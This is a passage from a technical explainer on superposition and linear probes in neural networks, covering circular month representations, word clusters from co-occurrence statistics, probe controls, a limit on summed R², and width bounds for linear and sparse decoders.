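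The two solutions are idealised extremes, and a network can combine them. It can arrange correlated features so that most interference helps, then use a ReLU and a negative bias to remove the interference that doesn't. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, so the evidence comes from experiments.

### Twelve months on a circle

Their smallest experiment used artificial documents that contain some of the twelve months. For each document, the program picks a month, shifts its position on the calendar circle slightly at random, and includes each month with a probability that decreases with its distance from the shifted position. At the default settings, the chosen month appears in about 95% of documents and the opposite month in about 0.1%.

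Without a ReLU, the autoencoder projected the months onto the top principal components of the data, which arrange them in a circle. With a ReLU, it did the same at widths below six. At widths from six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs (pointing in opposite directions), as in the original toy model. At a width of twelve, the months had nearly perpendicular directions and no longer formed a circle.

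Six is the smallest width at which twelve features can form six pairs with an axis each. The switch probably happens because the circle captures only the variation that the months share. After fixing the position, the program draws each month separately, so every month has some variance of its own and the covariance has full rank. Similarly, on two other data sets, with features arranged on a figure of eight and on a sphere, the linear and ReLU networks agreed at widths of two and three and diverged in wider layers. The data's covariance did not change with width, so a layer without a circle can still come from data with cyclic correlations.

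### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues then built a larger test from real text, again with known features. They defined one on/off feature for each of the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is active if its word appears anywhere in them. They trained the autoencoder to compress about 1.6 million of these samples.

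At a width of 200, a two-dimensional map of the word directions showed separate clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight norms. This evidence is mostly visual, although two other mapping methods also showed the clusters. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with R² below 0.3, fell into meaningful clusters, so a word's direction can be close to those of related words when the layer barely encodes whether the word was present.

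The months formed a circle in a network of width 1,000. PCA on the raw month data also gave a circle. An affine decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. No two of their directions were perpendicular, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

Individual words show how helping and filtering combine. When "Christmas" is the only active word, the network reconstructs it as about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" raise the estimate, and in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas", the other words improve its reconstruction. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. The reconstruction of "Beatles" depends even more on context, with an R² above 0.5 on real samples but close to zero when the word appears alone. If related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias hold the estimate down. Because the network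 relies on context to reconstruct these words, it underestimates them in unusual contexts.

In a network of width 800, with a threshold of R² = 0.5, the researchers counted 522 words in linear superposition, all of them the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The first count probably overstates the role of constructive interference, because an affine decoder also succeeds on features whose directions are nearly perpendicular to the rest, as those of frequent words tend to be. As width increased, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered shape.

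The clusters and circles also appeared with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in a two-layer transformer. The transformer's task was to predict which words had already appeared in the text, which is itself a bag-of-words problem, so the transformer result is weak evidence about networks that learn to predict the next word.

### Circles and clusters from text statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They start from a matrix M that compares how often two words occur near each other, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would by chance:

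Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Methods such as word2vec approximately learn the top eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that Mᵢⱼ = K(i − j). Multiplying M by a wave around the year then returns the same wave, scaled:

Σⱼ K(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σₛ K(s) cos(2πks/12).

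The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue. For k = 1, the two waves place the months on a circle in calendar order. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months, the k = 1 waves have the largest eigenvalue and the circle appears in the top two principal components. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. The same calculation applies to Prieto and colleagues' months, whose covariance is also cyclic.

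*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked the assumption on 17 million words of Wikipedia text. The average value of M at each separation predicted the values for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87. The paper also extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, the co-occurrence of the 24 major and minor chords changes little if every chord is transposed or inverted. From this the paper derived the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory, and it closely matched the leading plane of the chord embeddings.

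Clusters can be derived in a similar way. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied a matrix that records which words ever follow which contexts. In an idealised model that can choose its context vectors freely, training drives the word vectors towards the leading singular vectors of the centred matrix. Words that follow similar contexts end up close together. In a small example, the signs of a few leading coordinates separated animals from plants, then mammals from other animals, then cats from other mammals. The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as words, so these clusters arise without any shortage of dimensions and are not evidence of superposition. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies when semantic geometry emerges without co-occurrence statistics to drive it, using controlled settings in which each context has a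 single correct next token.

### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Some circles appear even when the inputs are uncorrelated. To explain them, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is "cat", that a linear classifier can detect. A value-coding feature is a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, that an affine decoder can recover. Two value-coding features plotted against each other can form a map or a circle, with or without superposition.

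They trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to say in which of eight compass directions one US city lies from another. No pair of numbers or cities occurred more than once, so the inputs had no correlations to copy. In the city network, a linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then removed parts of the representation:

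| Part of the representation kept | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.4% | 3.1% |

These networks evidently compute with the coordinates and angles. Prieto and colleagues intend their co-occurrence check to distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding ones. A shape that matches the co-occurrence correlations suggests superposed presence-coding features, while a shape without such correlations suggests value-coding features.

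The test can fail when the correlations are indirect. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their co-occurrences with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" also reflect the time of year. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not. An analyst who looked only at correlations between months could not have explained the circle and might have wrongly concluded that the months were value-coding. In the city network, the relevant statistics include the targets as well as the inputs, because the correct answers depend on the map.

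### Running the analysis on the inputs

A circle or cluster in the activations may come from the covariance of the data, so the analyst should run the same analysis on the input statistics. If the features are labelled, the analyst can replace the activation vectors with the feature values, centre them and compute their SVD. If the layer uses the linear solution exactly, the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors and the activation covariance C = WΣWᵀ has the m largest eigenvalues of Σ, so the two spectra should match. Shuffling the labels shows how good a match to expect by chance. For the months, Storan and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the predicted and learned positions, compared with 0.35 after shuffling.

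In the triangle-and-heptagon example, the covariance of the ten labels has the eigenvalue 1/3 twice, 1/7 six times and 0 twice. A linear autoencoder of width four would therefore keep the triangle plane and any two of the six day dimensions. The covariance explains the triangle, although any three equally common, mutually exclusive features would give the same shape. It is compatible with the heptagon but doesn't favour it over other arrangements of the days, so their calendar order would have to come from something else, perhaps the surrounding words.

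The choice of text matters too. Storan and colleagues reanalysed activations from Mistral Large 2, a language model in which 188 stars and constellations lie roughly on a sphere that matches the sky. They found no such pattern in 17 million words of Wikipedia, but did find it in four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 words. Cosine similarity to the true positions was 0.55 for the guides, 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the model. However, they had selected the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics correlated with positions in the sky. The match therefore shows that some texts contain the pattern, but is weaker evidence that the model learned it from such texts.

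A good match still leaves several questions open, including whether the shape represents many features or one, which also came up with the day plane. The Wikipedia months were first treated as twelve separate features, but a single continuous feature, the time of year, could have caused their co-occurrences. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) treats such shapes as representing a single feature and argues that cosine similarities between activations can encode distances along it.

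A layer's activations can show a strong pattern tied to a property without holding usable information about that property. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which vary with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The raw frequencies of numbers in text have the same periods. A linear probe could read the last digit from a transformer's embeddings, scoring 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The period-10 pattern was stronger in the embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of network, but the probe scored no better than chance on them. The LSTM's embeddings varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the ten groups overlapped.

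Fu and colleagues also retrained the transformer on altered text, which tests causes more directly than comparing shapes. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn according to the original frequencies, the periodic pattern remained but the probe performed at chance. Swapping numbers between texts, which breaks their link to the surrounding words, lowered the probe's score from 85 to 29. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the periodic pattern, but whether the probe can read the digits depends on how numbers occur with words and with each other.

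A partial match is harder to interpret. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) predicted the coordinates of places from fixed word vectors and from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.88 for the language model. Fixed vectors for specific Wikipedia entries reached 0.79 on the places they covered, with a median error of 2,448 km, while the model reached about 0.9 on the same places, with a median error of 758 km. The remaining gap could come from a better internal map or from richer word associations, and the comparison can't separate the two. Knowing only a place's country would give an R² of about 0.96.

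## What can a linear probe establish?

A linear probe tests whether a layer holds a particular property in usable form, which neither the spectrum nor the statistics of the text show. Researchers train this affine map to predict a labelled property from recorded activations. A high score on new data means that a weighted sum of the layer's coordinates tracks the property. Random networks can also produce high scores, so researchers compare probes with several kinds of control. The scores are also relevant to superposition, because the R² values of uncorrelated features cannot add up to more than the width of the layer.

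### Training and scoring a probe

The network's own weights stay fixed. For each of N inputs, the researcher records the activation vector hₙ and a label fₙ, sets some inputs aside for testing, and uses the rest to find the weights a and the constant b that minimise

Σₙ (fₙ − aᵀhₙ − b)² + λ|a|².

The last term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The researcher chooses λ on a separate set of inputs, and reports R² on the test inputs. With unlimited data and no penalty, the best probe and its score are

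a = C⁻¹Cov(h, f) and R² = Cov(h, f)ᵀC⁻¹Cov(h, f) / Var[f],

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations.

A classifier converts the same affine score into a category. For a yes-or-no property, it outputs "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold, and for several categories, it picks the one with the highest score. This step is non-linear, so a perfect classifier does not imply that any affine map recovers the feature's value. Accuracy also depends on how common each answer is, so a probe that always outputs "not Monday" is right on six days out of seven.

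Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose that every claim of linear representation should specify the model, layer, feature, data, loss function and tolerance. The choice of feature alone can determine the result. They cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A stone is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no affine function of ownership and turn can compute this.

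### A limit on the sum of R²

Suppose that d features are mutually uncorrelated and that each has its own best affine probe. Their R² values then add up to at most m, the width of the layer. The proof treats random variables as vectors whose inner product is their covariance, so that uncorrelated variables are perpendicular:

1. Subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. The results, g₁ to g_d, are perpendicular unit vectors.
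2. The m centred coordinates of h span a space of r dimensions, where r is at most m. Choose uncorrelated variables e₁ to eᵣ with unit variance that span the same space, such as the rescaled principal components.
3. The best affine prediction of gᵢ is its projection onto this space, Σⱼ E[gᵢeⱼ]eⱼ. Therefore Rᵢ² = Σⱼ E[gᵢeⱼ]².
4. For any one eⱼ, the numbers E[gᵢeⱼ] are its components along the perpendicular unit vectors gᵢ. By Bessel's inequality, their squares add up to at most E[eⱼ²] = 1.
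5. Adding up over all r variables gives Σᵢ Rᵢ² ≤ r ≤ m.

The proof doesn't use the additive model, so the limit holds however the network computes h. The limit is well known for dynamical systems with a trained linear readout, where the counterpart of R² is called information processing capacity. *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) states that total capacity is at most the number of state variables. *Innovation Capacity of Dynamical Learning Systems* (2026) uses the same projection argument and writes total capacity as the trace of a product of projections. Noise lowers the total, as *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations* (2026) explains. In the proof, this is the case where the variables eⱼ vary partly for reasons unrelated to the listed features.

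Linear probes on a layer of width 100 can reach an R² of at least 0.9 on at most 111 uncorrelated features. High scores on many more features than dimensions therefore require correlated features. In general, for a layer of width m, the total R² across features cannot exceed the sum of the m largest eigenvalues of the features' correlation matrix. This sum equals m when the features are uncorrelated and can be much larger when they are not. An analyst who finds 500 readable features in a layer of width 100 should examine the correlations among the labels before drawing conclusions about the layer.

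### Exact triangle features, poorly recovered days

In the triangle-and-heptagon example, write x for the two coordinates in the triangle plane and y for the two in the day plane. An affine probe can undo the hidden rotation, so the rotation does not affect its score. The best probes are

f̂ᵢ = 1/3 + (2/3)uᵢ·x for the triangle features and

b̂ₖ = 1/7 + (2/7)vₖ·y for the days.

When triangle feature i is active, uᵢ·x is 1 and the probe returns 1. When another is active, uᵢ·x is −½ and the probe returns 0. The recovery is exact because each input has exactly one active triangle feature.

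If the three features switched on independently with the same variance s², the covariance matrix of x would be (3/2)s²I. The covariance between x and fᵢ would be s²uᵢ, which gives

R² = (s²uᵢ)ᵀ (2/(3s²)) (s²uᵢ) / s² = 2/3.

The variance cancels, so the score is 2/3 whether the features are active on half of the inputs or on one in a million. Sparsity alone does not help an affine probe. The three scores add up to 2, the dimension of the plane. More generally, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, R² equals the leverage ℓᵢ that Ivanov and colleagues used to analyze the frame operator.

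For the days, the covariance between y and bₖ is vₖ/7, the covariance matrix of y is ½I, and the variance of bₖ is 6/49, so R² = (2/49)/(6/49) = 1/3. This is slightly better than the 2/7 that seven independent features would get. The ten scores add up to 3 × 1 + 7 × 1/3 = 5⅓, which exceeds the width of four because the features are correlated. This total equals the general limit, which is the sum of the four largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix (3/2, 3/2, 7/6 and 7/6).

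The days are barely linearly represented if we measure the probes by squared error, but applying a threshold to their outputs classifies every day perfectly. The Monday probe returns 0.43 on Monday, 0.32 on Sunday and Tuesday, 0.08 on Saturday and Wednesday, and −0.11 on Thursday and Friday. Any threshold between 0.32 and 0.43 therefore identifies Monday without error, and the same method works for the other six days.

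The number of perfect classifiers has no limit like the one on R². With p equally likely points on a circle, each feature has an R² of 2/(p − 1), but a straight line can always separate one point from the rest. For the 365 days of a year, R² falls to 0.005 while accuracy stays at 100%. However, the margin becomes tiny. A date's direction has an inner product of 1 with its own activation and 0.99985 with the next day's, so slight noise would make the classifier unreliable.

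### Held-out data and shuffled labels

A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Without a penalty, regression on random labels has an expected R² of m/(N − 1) on its training data, where m is the width of the activations and N is the number of inputs. With a width of 4,096 and 5,000 inputs, that is 0.82. On new inputs, the same probe would do worse than always predicting the average label.

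The test inputs should also differ from the training inputs in whatever way the claim requires. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed the image model DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. Predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions when training and test scenes shared a drawing style, and 0.65 when the styles differed. The probe directions partly transferred across styles, but the predicted values could be far off, with R² as low as −58.8, because the activations had different scales.

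A permutation test checks whether a score could arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the inputs, trains a new probe, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. A small p-value lets us reject the hypothesis that labels and activations are unrelated, but rejecting it establishes little. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) also uses shuffled labels to measure the size of the effect, reporting 1 − (probe error / error on shuffled labels). With squared error, this is close to R² if the probe trained on shuffled labels predicts the average. If that probe overfits, its error rises and the measure overstates the real probe's performance.

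Shuffling labels should preserve any structure that could make the task easy for uninteresting reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into a model. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well by reading only the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure.

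### Control tasks and selectivity

Some probes succeed by memorising which words have which labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they found:

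| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorisation. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

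The labels in a control task are random, but they depend on the word, which activations do encode. This weakens the assumption that activations cannot encode the labels and that the task therefore measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it appear the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity may therefore reflect either a powerful probe or a layer in which words are easy to identify.

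### What random networks make readable

A stricter control applies the same probe to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this with 100 random versions of each model. Linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT with accuracy well above chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. The test used only 1,000 sentences, and accuracy trended upwards in the later layers, so training may have had an effect too small to detect. For part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers outperformed the random networks.

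The paper also probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the coordinates of places. The word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top of them reduced it to 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the gap between trained and random was clearly significant. Much of what a probe recovers is therefore already present in the input and remains after random layers are applied.

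A linear probe can score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), linear probes for the drug-likeness of molecules scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trained transformers on properties of permutations, then probed them for other properties. The average R² was 0.215 for random networks, 0.21 after training on one property, and 0.31 after training on eight.

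Kutluozen and colleagues explain that this happens because a wide random layer computes many non-linear functions of its input, and weighted sums of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth target. In their simulation, linear probes on random layers with about 100 units recovered each of two hidden numbers with an R² of nearly 1. These values sum to about 2, well within the limit of about 100 for a layer of that size. The limit restricts how many uncorrelated features can be read at once, and a probe for one feature does not show how much of the layer that feature occupies.

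They therefore recommend also running the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the features and measuring how much of the activation variance this explains. With twelve object positions as the features, the reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for a random network. The ordinary R² was 0.88 for DINOv3 and 0.33 for the random network, though choosing the ridge penalty by cross-validation raised the random network's score to 0.66. Twelve features can explain at most as much variance as the top twelve principal axes. In one drawing style, DINOv3 reached 35% of that maximum and the random network reached 5%.

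The reverse score can also be high when the forward score is low. In the triangle-and-heptagon example, the ten labels determine the activation vector through h = Wf, so the reverse R² is 1, yet no affine probe recovers a day with an R² above 1/3. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that high probe scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear encoding. A low reverse score does not rule out a linear encoding either, because rare features in superposition contribute little variance even when the encoding is perfectly linear.

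### Sparse probing

A sparse probe can use only a small number of neurons, k, rather than every neuron in the layer as an ordinary linear probe can. The researcher selects the k neurons by how well they predict the label. This tests whether a feature is concentrated in particular neurons. Rotating the layer's activations changes the sparse probe's result, but not the score of an unpenalised full probe.

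How well a one-neuron probe can recover the first triangle feature depends on the hidden rotation. Without the rotation, the feature's direction could lie along one neuron, and a probe on that neuron would have an R² of 1. The example's neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so after the rotation each neuron's R² is the square of the direction's component along it. The four values add up to 1, so they average ¼. If a sparse probe fails where a full one succeeds, the feature is spread across neurons, which is no more evidence of superposition than polysemantic neurons are.

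Researchers also apply sparse probes to the entries of a sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder found the example's ten features, one entry would recover each day exactly. This would not contradict the R² of 1/3, because the encoder contains a ReLU and the combined decoder is therefore not an affine function of h. In real models the advantage is less clear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse-autoencoder entries did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

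### Statistical tests of linear representation

Lee and colleagues identify two papers that treat linear representation as a statistical hypothesis. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings are sums of attribute vectors. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of attributes and of embedding coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other. They then left out one combination of attributes at a time, fitted a vector to each attribute on the remaining data, and predicted the missing embedding by adding its attributes' vectors. They simulated the null hypothesis, that attributes and embeddings are unrelated, by shuffling the pairs.

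For sentence embeddings from SBERT, the predicted and actual vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.49 after shuffling. The correct embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction in 59% of cases, compared with 4% after shuffling. The shuffled comparison was essential for an untrained BERT, where the similarity was 0.988 for both real and shuffled pairs because the embeddings all point in nearly the same direction.

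Rejecting this null does not show that the additive model fits well. When the researchers predicted word2vec vectors from roots and suffixes, the similarity was only 0.44, yet this was higher than for every shuffled version. A strongly non-linear relationship could also score higher than the shuffled data, so the test cannot establish linearity without a non-linear alternative to compare against.

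The additive test rules out some codes. If each of the 21 combinations in the triangle-and-heptagon example had its own unrelated vector, 20 of the vectors would not predict the remaining one. In the actual example they predict it exactly, and all four canonical correlations are 1. A code can therefore pass both tests even when no affine probe can recover the days.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that a classifier trained to the optimum recovers the hidden variables behind its data up to a linear map, if the data form clusters of a particular shape on a sphere. On artificial data of this kind, held-out R² was 0.998 with five hidden variables and 0.82 with twenty. They also used linear classifiers to read human-labelled attributes of photographs, such as brightness, from two trained image models, and tested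 the accuracies against 50%. Because they made 85 comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.05/85, or about 0.0006.

Most attributes passed. But some, including "darker" and "brighter", could also be read from untrained models or from raw pixels, so beating chance does not show that training created the representation. Each test also used ten runs that resampled the same photographs, which probably makes the p-values too small. Lee and colleagues object more generally that such tests can reject a particular account of unstructured embeddings but cannot confirm that the embeddings are linear.

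### Angles between probe directions

Superposition is defined in terms of the encoding directions wᵢ, and the best probe for a feature usually points in a different direction, so the angles between probes are not a reliable measure of superposition. If the features are uncorrelated and h = Wf, the probe aᵢ is proportional to C⁻¹wᵢ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which other features add variance. The probe and encoding directions agree when the activations have equal variance in every direction, as they do in the triangle-and-heptagon example.

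For example, the "cat" and "happy" directions are 60 degrees apart, but the probes that read them without error, (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15), are 120 degrees apart. Features with perpendicular directions can also have probes that are far from perpendicular. Suppose two features with unit variance have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third feature with variance 2 has a direction halfway between them. The best probes for the first two are proportional to (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which are 143 degrees apart. Each probe subtracts some of the other coordinate to reduce interference from the third feature.

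In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the columns of V are the probes and the columns of W are the encoding directions. WᵀW measures overlap between encoding directions, and VᵀW measures interference. The angles between probes come from VᵀV, which measures neither overlap between encoding directions nor interference.

Correlated labels can also make a probe find a feature that the layer doesn't encode. If a layer encodes "December" but not "Christmas", a probe for "Christmas" will still find the "December" direction, so the two probes will be parallel. Regressing the activations on all features together estimates encoding directions better, but it doesn't determine them uniquely when features are mutually exclusive. For example, the three triangle values always sum to 1, so adding the same vector to all three directions and subtracting it from the constant term changes the angles between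 the directions but leaves every activation the same.

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, used probe directions to look for superposition in networks that process graphs. Each probe detected whether a node belonged to a cycle of a particular length, from three to six nodes. The layers had 16 dimensions for these four features, but two of the probes were almost parallel, with an absolute cosine above 0.9, in 44% to 88% of training runs with average pooling, depending on the architecture. Pertl and colleagues interpret this as superposition that remains even when there are more than enough dimensions.

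The layers may instead have failed to distinguish the cycles. A probe for triangles and a probe for squares would be parallel if both detected a general signal for short cycles. The researchers kept every probe with an AUROC of at least 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, so some of the features may have been too hard to recover to count as superposed.

Nearly perpendicular probes are weak evidence that a network represents features separately, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are typically nearly perpendicular too, with a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that even random concepts can appear nearly orthogonal in language models. Pertl and colleagues therefore compared the angles between their probes with those between random vectors, using the effective rank of the probe directions as the dimension instead of the layer's full width.

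## What does a nonlinear decoder add?

A nonlinear decoder can recover features that no affine probe recovers accurately, and the limit on the sum of R² does not apply to it. It can also compute a property that the network never represented. A nonlinear probe can therefore outperform a linear one for reasons that don't involve superposition.

### Two features in one dimension

Take h = f₁ − f₂ again, but let the two features switch on independently, each with probability p. Shi and colleagues work through this case. The covariance between f₁ and h is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of f₁, and the variance of h is twice as large. The best affine decoder therefore scores

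R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

at every value of p. The scores for f₁ and f₂ add up to 1, the width of the layer, so no affine decoder can do better in total.

ReLU(h) recovers f₁ correctly unless both features are active, when h is 0 and the decoder misses f₁. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error is p² and

R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

The score is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, so the total for the two features approaches 2 in a single dimension. Sparsity helps the ReLU decoder but not the affine one. The affine decoder is off by about ½ whenever exactly one feature is active. For rare features, its squared error therefore shrinks in proportion to p, as does the variance of the feature, while the ReLU decoder's squared error shrinks as p².

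The advantage disappears when features are frequent. Above p = 1/3, ReLU(h) scores worse than the affine decoder. At p = 1/2, even the best possible decoder, which returns the average of f₁ for each value of h, has an R² of only 1/2. No decoder can tell whether both features are active or neither is, because h is 0 in both cases.

The encoding is linear, but decoding it accurately requires a nonlinear function. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score does not necessarily mean that a feature is absent. A linear classifier would not even reveal a problem here, because the rule "f₁ is active if h exceeds ½" is wrong on only a fraction p² of inputs.

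The days in the triangle-and-heptagon example behave similarly. With y again standing for the two coordinates in the day plane, the decoder

b̂ₖ = ReLU(2.66 vₖ·y − 1.66)

returns 1 on day k and 0 on every other day, because vₖ·y is 1 on day k and at most 0.62 otherwise. R² rises from 1/3 to 1, so the days are in non-linear superposition. The decoder also multiplies any noise along vₖ by 2.66. For the 365 dates of a year, this factor would be about 6,700.

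### How wide must the layer be?

Suppose that at most k of d features are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one linear map to recover every feature to within an error ε on every such input. They proved that a width proportional to k² log(d)/ε² is enough and that, for a fixed ε, the width must grow at least as fast as k² log(d/k)/log k. The required width grows only logarithmically with d, so a layer can hold exponentially many features if few are active at once.

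The proof that a width of k² log(d)/ε² is enough uses random feature directions with entries of ±1/√m. At this width, every pair of directions probably has an inner product smaller than ε/k in magnitude. Reading a feature along its own direction then picks up interference from at most k others, which adds up to less than ε.

Proving that roughly k² dimensions are necessary is harder, because a feature's probe vector can differ from its direction. Garg and colleagues consider the d × d matrix of inner products between probe vectors and feature directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most m. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that if m is small, such a matrix has a large off-diagonal entry, and so does the submatrix for any large enough subset of the features. Large entries are therefore so common that some probe vector responds to at least 2k other features with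 strength above ε/k. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating k such features together pushes the error above ε.

Sparse recovery needs much less width because its decoder is not linear. Basis pursuit, a standard method, returns the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h. For suitable feature directions, it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features at a width of about k log(d/k). It fits all features jointly, so it can attribute part of h to one feature instead of letting that part distort the readings of the others. Like any decoder, it would still fail on the triangle features if all three could be active at once.

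Adding a ReLU to a linear probe does not achieve this saving. Garg and colleagues proved that on/off features need the same order of width even if the probe has a bias and an increasing activation function, because the output is positive exactly when a weighted sum exceeds some threshold. This is consistent with the two-feature example because the theorem applies to probes that must never fail, whereas the ReLU in that example lowers the average error but still fails when both features are active.

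*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* allows failures and obtains a width proportional to k log d for a linear readout. It assumes random feature directions that are independent of the feature values. Each active feature then contributes interference of about 1/√m. Because the signs are random, the k contributions partly cancel and sum to about √(k/m), rather than the k/√m they would reach if they all had the same sign. Keeping the sum below ε therefore requires a width of k/ε² instead of k²/ε². The guarantee applies to any one set of active features chosen in advance, not to all possible sets at once.

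The formulas in the two proofs give a sense of scale. The table assumes a million features, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure for the random directions:

| Decoder and guarantee | Width for 10 active features | Width for 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, for every input | 26,000 | 2.6 million |
| Linear, for one set chosen in advance | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Sparse recovery, for every input | 115 × a constant | 921 × a constant |

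The linear widths are sufficient rather than necessary. The figure of 2.6 million is worse than giving every feature its own dimension.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same difference between typical and worst cases for a ReLU decoder that only has to identify which features are active. With random inputs and well-spread directions, it can handle on the order of m/log d active features, but the number guaranteed for every input is only about √m.

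Trained networks may not meet the assumption of random directions. If "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions and often occur together, their interference does not cancel. The high-probability paper calls its connection to language models speculative.

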